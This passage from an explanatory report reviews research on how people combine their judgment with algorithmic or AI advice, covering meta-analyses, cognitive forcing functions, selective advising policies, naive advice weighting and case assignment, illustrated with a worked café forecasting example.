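Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but tasks that people do well differ from other tasks in many ways, so the comparison can't establish the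 cause.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

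In the update to the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better where the two divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis had only four results of this kind, with a positive but non-significant average (g = 0.22). The update's finding is still exploratory, because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They also used AI agents to search for the studies and extract the numbers, and checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

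### Limits on adjustment

In the test-score experiments, limiting how far people could adjust the algorithm's estimates reduced errors, but only because it kept people close to a model that was more accurate than they were. Such a limit also prevents people from fully correcting the algorithm's worst mistakes, even when they recognise them.

Allegheny County used a softer limit by letting screeners reject a "mandatory" label if a supervisor agreed. Such a rule makes large changes harder without ruling them out, but the county had no comparison group for measuring the effect of the approval step.

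### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also slow people down by requiring an answer before showing the advice, imposing a short wait or showing the advice only on request. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that they reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations of the AI's advice did. However, there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they trusted and liked it. The measures were most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

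A measure can reduce people's acceptance of wrong advice without making them better at telling it from right advice. Suppose that Marta and the software disagree on 100 applications, and the software is right on 70 of them. If a compulsory wait lowers her acceptance rate by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong advice, she avoids 3 errors but makes 7 new ones. To find out whether a measure helps people tell right advice from wrong, researchers also have to report how it affects their acceptance of right advice.

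Requiring people to make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice has had mixed results. It made no detectable difference in the mock court cases, but it slightly raised scores in Green and Chen's 2019 experiments on real defendants' cases. Noti and Chen (2022) reanalyzed the defendant data from those experiments in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. In 36% of the cases, people's first prediction was closer to the outcome than the model's. In 32% of these, people made their prediction worse after seeing the model's.

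### Telling people how accurate they and the algorithm are

People who know which kinds of case an algorithm judges better than they do could use it only for those. Psychologists in Sydney tested whether students would do this when judging whether dots on a screen were drifting left or right. The students were nearly always right on easy images and close to guessing on hard ones. They read that an algorithm was right 70% of the time on both.

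In the second of three experiments, 162 students could press a key and wait a second to see the algorithm's answer. They asked for it on about 8% of the easy images and on 30% to 40% of the hard ones. Students who had practised on hard images asked for help with hard images more often.

| | Easy images right | Hard images right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone, during training | 94% | 53% | 73.5% |
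| Algorithm alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Students who could ask for advice | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Own answer when easy, algorithm's when hard | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

The students and the algorithm together did better than either did alone, and achieved about half the improvement that the best simple strategy offered. In a third experiment, the psychologists explained that strategy to some of the students, but this did not significantly increase how often they asked for advice on hard images (56%, compared with 47% without the explanation).

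The students distinguished between kinds of image, but showed little sign of distinguishing right advice from wrong on the hard ones. When they asked for advice on a hard image, they agreed with it at least 83% of the time on average, whether it was right or wrong. People can learn from accuracy information where the algorithm is generally strong, but not which of its answers in that area are wrong.

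All participants in the Sydney experiments knew the algorithm's accuracy, so the experiments can't show how much knowing it contributed. But practice made share-price forecasters rely much less on the bad algorithm, which suggests that knowing one's own accuracy matters. To give staff this knowledge, an organisation would have to test them on cases with known answers, separately for each kind of case.

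Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, found that people were much better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Their 132 participants named the objects in distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories such as dog, oven and truck. One group had an AI that was less accurate than people, another had one that was about as accurate, and the last had one that was more accurate, with a third of the participants in each group. All three groups did better with the AI than without it, and came close to the score they would have got by choosing the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

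These people had full discretion and saw the AI's answer from the start, so people can tell good advice from bad without having to make their own judgment first. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that they did well because people are experts at recognising everyday objects, they had to rate their confidence in each answer, and they saw the correct answer after every image. The AI's display may also have helped, because darker shading marked the categories the AI rated as more likely. The experiment didn't vary any of these factors separately. Immediate feedback also isn't always available. A bail judge may wait months for an outcome and never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved.

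### Giving all advice the same weight

The people who make the final decision often have information that the algorithm lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong argue that people use this information badly because they give the algorithm roughly the same weight in every case. They call this naive advice weighting. It leads people to over-rely on the algorithm when their own information is valuable and to under-rely on it when they have nothing to add.

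Suppose the café's software forecasts demand for 60 croissants on both Tuesday and Wednesday. The manager tends to underestimate ordinary demand, which she puts at 40 when it is really 60. She also knows that a conference next door will bring in 30 more customers on Wednesday who will each want a croissant. The software has no information about the conference.

| | Tuesday | Wednesday (conference) |
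|---|---|---|
| Software's forecast | 60 | 60 |
| Manager's own forecast | 40 | 70 |
| Actual demand | 60 | 90 |
| Order if she always splits the difference | 50 | 65 |
| Error | 10 | 25 |
| Order if she starts from 60 and adds only what the software doesn't know | 60 | 90 |
| Error | 0 | 0 |

With a constant weight of 0.5, she relies too little on the software on Tuesday and too much on Wednesday. Changing the weight each day would help, but on Wednesday every weighted average of the two forecasts lies between 60 and 70, so she would still be at least 20 short. Her own forecast combines her knowledge of the conference with her mistake about ordinary demand, and a weight can't separate them. She does better if she uses the software's forecast for ordinary demand and adds 30 for the conference.

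Balakrishnan and colleagues ran three online experiments. In the first, people predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions, and naive weighting increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second, the researchers told people which factors the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This reduced error by 25%, because people could better judge when and how far to depart from the algorithm. In the third, they reduced error by 34% by steering people away from weighting and towards adjusting the algorithm's predictions using only their private information, as in the table's last rows.

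This remedy improves discrimination directly, unlike a limit on adjustment. People in Zurich knew nothing that the model didn't, so if the remedy had worked perfectly there, they would have left every recommendation unchanged and had an average error of about 17.4 percentiles instead of 18.0. It is easy to use where somebody can list the algorithm's inputs. It will help less when a person can't say how much a piece of private information matters, such as a caseworker who senses that an applicant is hiding something.

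However, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* found in an experiment with forecasting software that showing people more of how the algorithm worked reduced their adjustments overall. Some participants appreciated the extra detail, while others were overwhelmed and confused. People may make fewer changes because they now know which ones are pointless, or because the display intimidates them, which would discourage useful changes too.

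### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen used a computer program to do part of the work of telling good advice from bad. Each participant first predicted a defendant's risk. The program, called the advising policy, then estimated whether a separate risk model's prediction was likely to be more accurate than the participant's. If so, it showed the model's prediction, and the participant could revise their own. If not, the participant's first prediction stood. The researchers trained the policy on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people.

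The test had 1,096 participants, who each judged 50 defendants. It used the same score as Green and Chen, and a prediction above 30% counted as "high risk".

| When people saw the model's prediction | Score | Weight on the advice | Violators rated low risk | Non-violators rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Always, after judging first | 0.770 | 0.32 | 41.8% | 38.0% |
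| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.77 | 43.6% | 39.4% |
| When the policy expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 | 51.4% | 22.9% |
| Only when it really was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 0.79 | 37.5% | 19.6% |

"Violators" are defendants who committed another crime or failed to appear. People with selective advice scored significantly higher than those who always got advice, although they saw it in only 37% of cases. They also scored higher than people who got advice at random times, so it mattered which cases came with advice. The policy in the last row requires knowing the future, but its score shows how much a better policy could gain. Only the group in that row scored higher than the model alone, which scored about 0.80.

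People gave much more weight to advice when they got it less often. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, and they also found it within the random group, where people who happened to get less advice followed it more closely. This makes the policy's mistakes more harmful, because people were probably inclined to accept the model's prediction when the policy wrongly displayed it. The policy was right about whether to advise in 74.1% of cases, while never advising would have been right in about 62.5% of them.

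The other drawback, shown in the fourth column of the table, is that people rated 51.4% of the violators as low risk with selective advice, compared with 41.8% when they always got advice. The way the researchers trained the policy may explain this. They counted the model's prediction as better than the participant's if it was closer to the outcome, which is 100% for defendants who commit a violation and 0% for those who don't. For example, if defendants have a true risk of 30%, the model may correctly predict 30%. If a participant says 40%, the model will be closer for the 70% who don't commit a violation. If the participant says 20%, which is equally wrong, the model will be closer only for the 30% who do. A policy trained on such outcomes learns to show advice that lowers a risk estimate and to withhold advice that raises one.

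Training the policy on differences in the average score would avoid this problem. For these defendants, a prediction of 30% scores 0.79 on average, while 20% and 40% both score 0.78.

Noti and Chen also report a second measure, one minus the distance between prediction and outcome, on which people with selective advice scored higher than the model (0.622 against about 0.60). That result deserves little weight, because about 32.6% of the defendants were violators, so someone who predicted 0% for everybody would have scored 0.674, more than any group in the experiment.

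Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, also consider the time and effort a person spends on advice that contradicts their own view. Their program gives advice only when the expected benefit justifies this effort and the person is likely to accept it. It did better than comparable methods, but only with simulated people. The program predicts acceptance partly from people's confidence in their own decisions, which is often a poor guide to their accuracy, so it might withhold advice from someone who is confident but wrong.

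### Assigning each case to a person or the algorithm

Case assignment gives some cases to the algorithm alone and the rest to a person, who need not see any advice. Nobody then has to recognise a bad recommendation while deciding a case, but whoever writes the assignment rule has to know in advance which kinds of case the algorithm handles badly.

The evidence from radiology favours dividing up the cases, but it comes from calculations based on how radiologists behaved. The online fact-checking experiment that followed is the best direct test, and almost all of its benefit came from this division.

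The drawback is that no person routinely checks the cases assigned to the algorithm. If a fault like the one in Allegheny County affected cases that the assignment rule classified as safe, nobody would be reading the files. In Europe, an organisation would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22 to let an algorithm alone decide matters such as loans or benefits.

### A worked example: software that fails on one day in ten

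Suppose the café's software is off by 5 croissants on average on ordinary days, which make up 90% of the year. On the other 10%, when there is an event nearby, it is off by 40. The manager's own forecasts are off by 10 on both kinds of day. If she works alone, her average error is 10. Under full delegation it is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5

Under limited adjustment, she can change the forecast by up to 5. If her changes on ordinary days cancel out, as they roughly did in the test-score experiments, and she always uses the full allowance in the right direction on event days, the average error is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 35 = 8.0. The error will be higher if she sometimes changes the forecast in the wrong direction on event days.

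Under full discretion, the result depends on when she uses the software. Let a be the share of ordinary days on which she orders what it recommends, and b the share of event days. On the remaining days she orders her own number. If her choices within each kind of day are unrelated to the size of the errors,

average error = 0.9 × (5a + 10(1 − a)) + 0.1 × (40b + 10(1 − b)) = 10 − 4.5a + 3b

The same formula applies to case assignment, where a is the share of ordinary days that the rule assigns to the software and b is the share of event days.

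| Arrangement | Ordinary days with the software's number (a) | Event days with the software's number (b) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | 100% | 100% | 8.5 |
| Limited adjustment, at best | Within 5 | Within 5 | 8.0 |
| Full discretion, no discrimination | 50% | 50% | 9.25 |
| Full discretion, good discrimination | 90% | 10% | 6.25 |
| Case assignment, rule finds every event day | 100% | 0% | 5.5 |
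| Case assignment, rule finds half of the event days | 100% | 50% | 7.0 |

Whether discretion or case assignment works better depends on how well the manager or the rule distinguishes event days from ordinary ones. If the manager can't tell them apart, a equals b and the error is 10 − 1.5a, which is never below the 8.5 of full delegation. If she distinguishes them well, full discretion beats both delegation and limited adjustment, and it also beats case assignment if the rule misses half of the event days.

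The share-price experiment gives a rough idea of what to expect from real people. Inexperienced forecasters who could enter any number gave the good algorithm a weight of 0.515 and the bad one 0.469. Using these weights for a and b gives an average error of about 9.1. After practice with feedback on their own errors, the weights were 0.435 and 0.171, which gives about 8.6. Even the practised forecasters would barely have matched full delegation, because they used the software too little on ordinary days. Blending the two forecasts might have reduced both average errors somewhat, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

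The benefit of assigning cases also depends on how large the software's errors are. If it were off by 15 on event days instead of 40, the average error would be 6.0 with full delegation and 5.5 with perfect case assignment. That 0.5 difference might be too small to justify writing a rule.

All of these figures assume that the manager has to use the arrangement. If she can refuse it and forecast alone, the average error also depends on how many managers accept it. In the original laboratory experiment, 32% of people accepted software they couldn't change, and 76% accepted it with limited adjustment. At those rates, the average error across all managers would be 9.5 with full delegation and 8.5 with limited adjustment. Perfect case assignment would give 8.6 if 32% of managers accepted it, and less if more did. The experiments on case assignment don't show how many people would agree to it.

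Where the arrangement is compulsory, a café whose event days all appear in the town's calendar should use case assignment, with a rule that gives those days to the manager and the rest to the software. But if she learns of a coach party only when it arrives, the rule cannot assign her that day, and she will need full discretion to order another 40 croissants.
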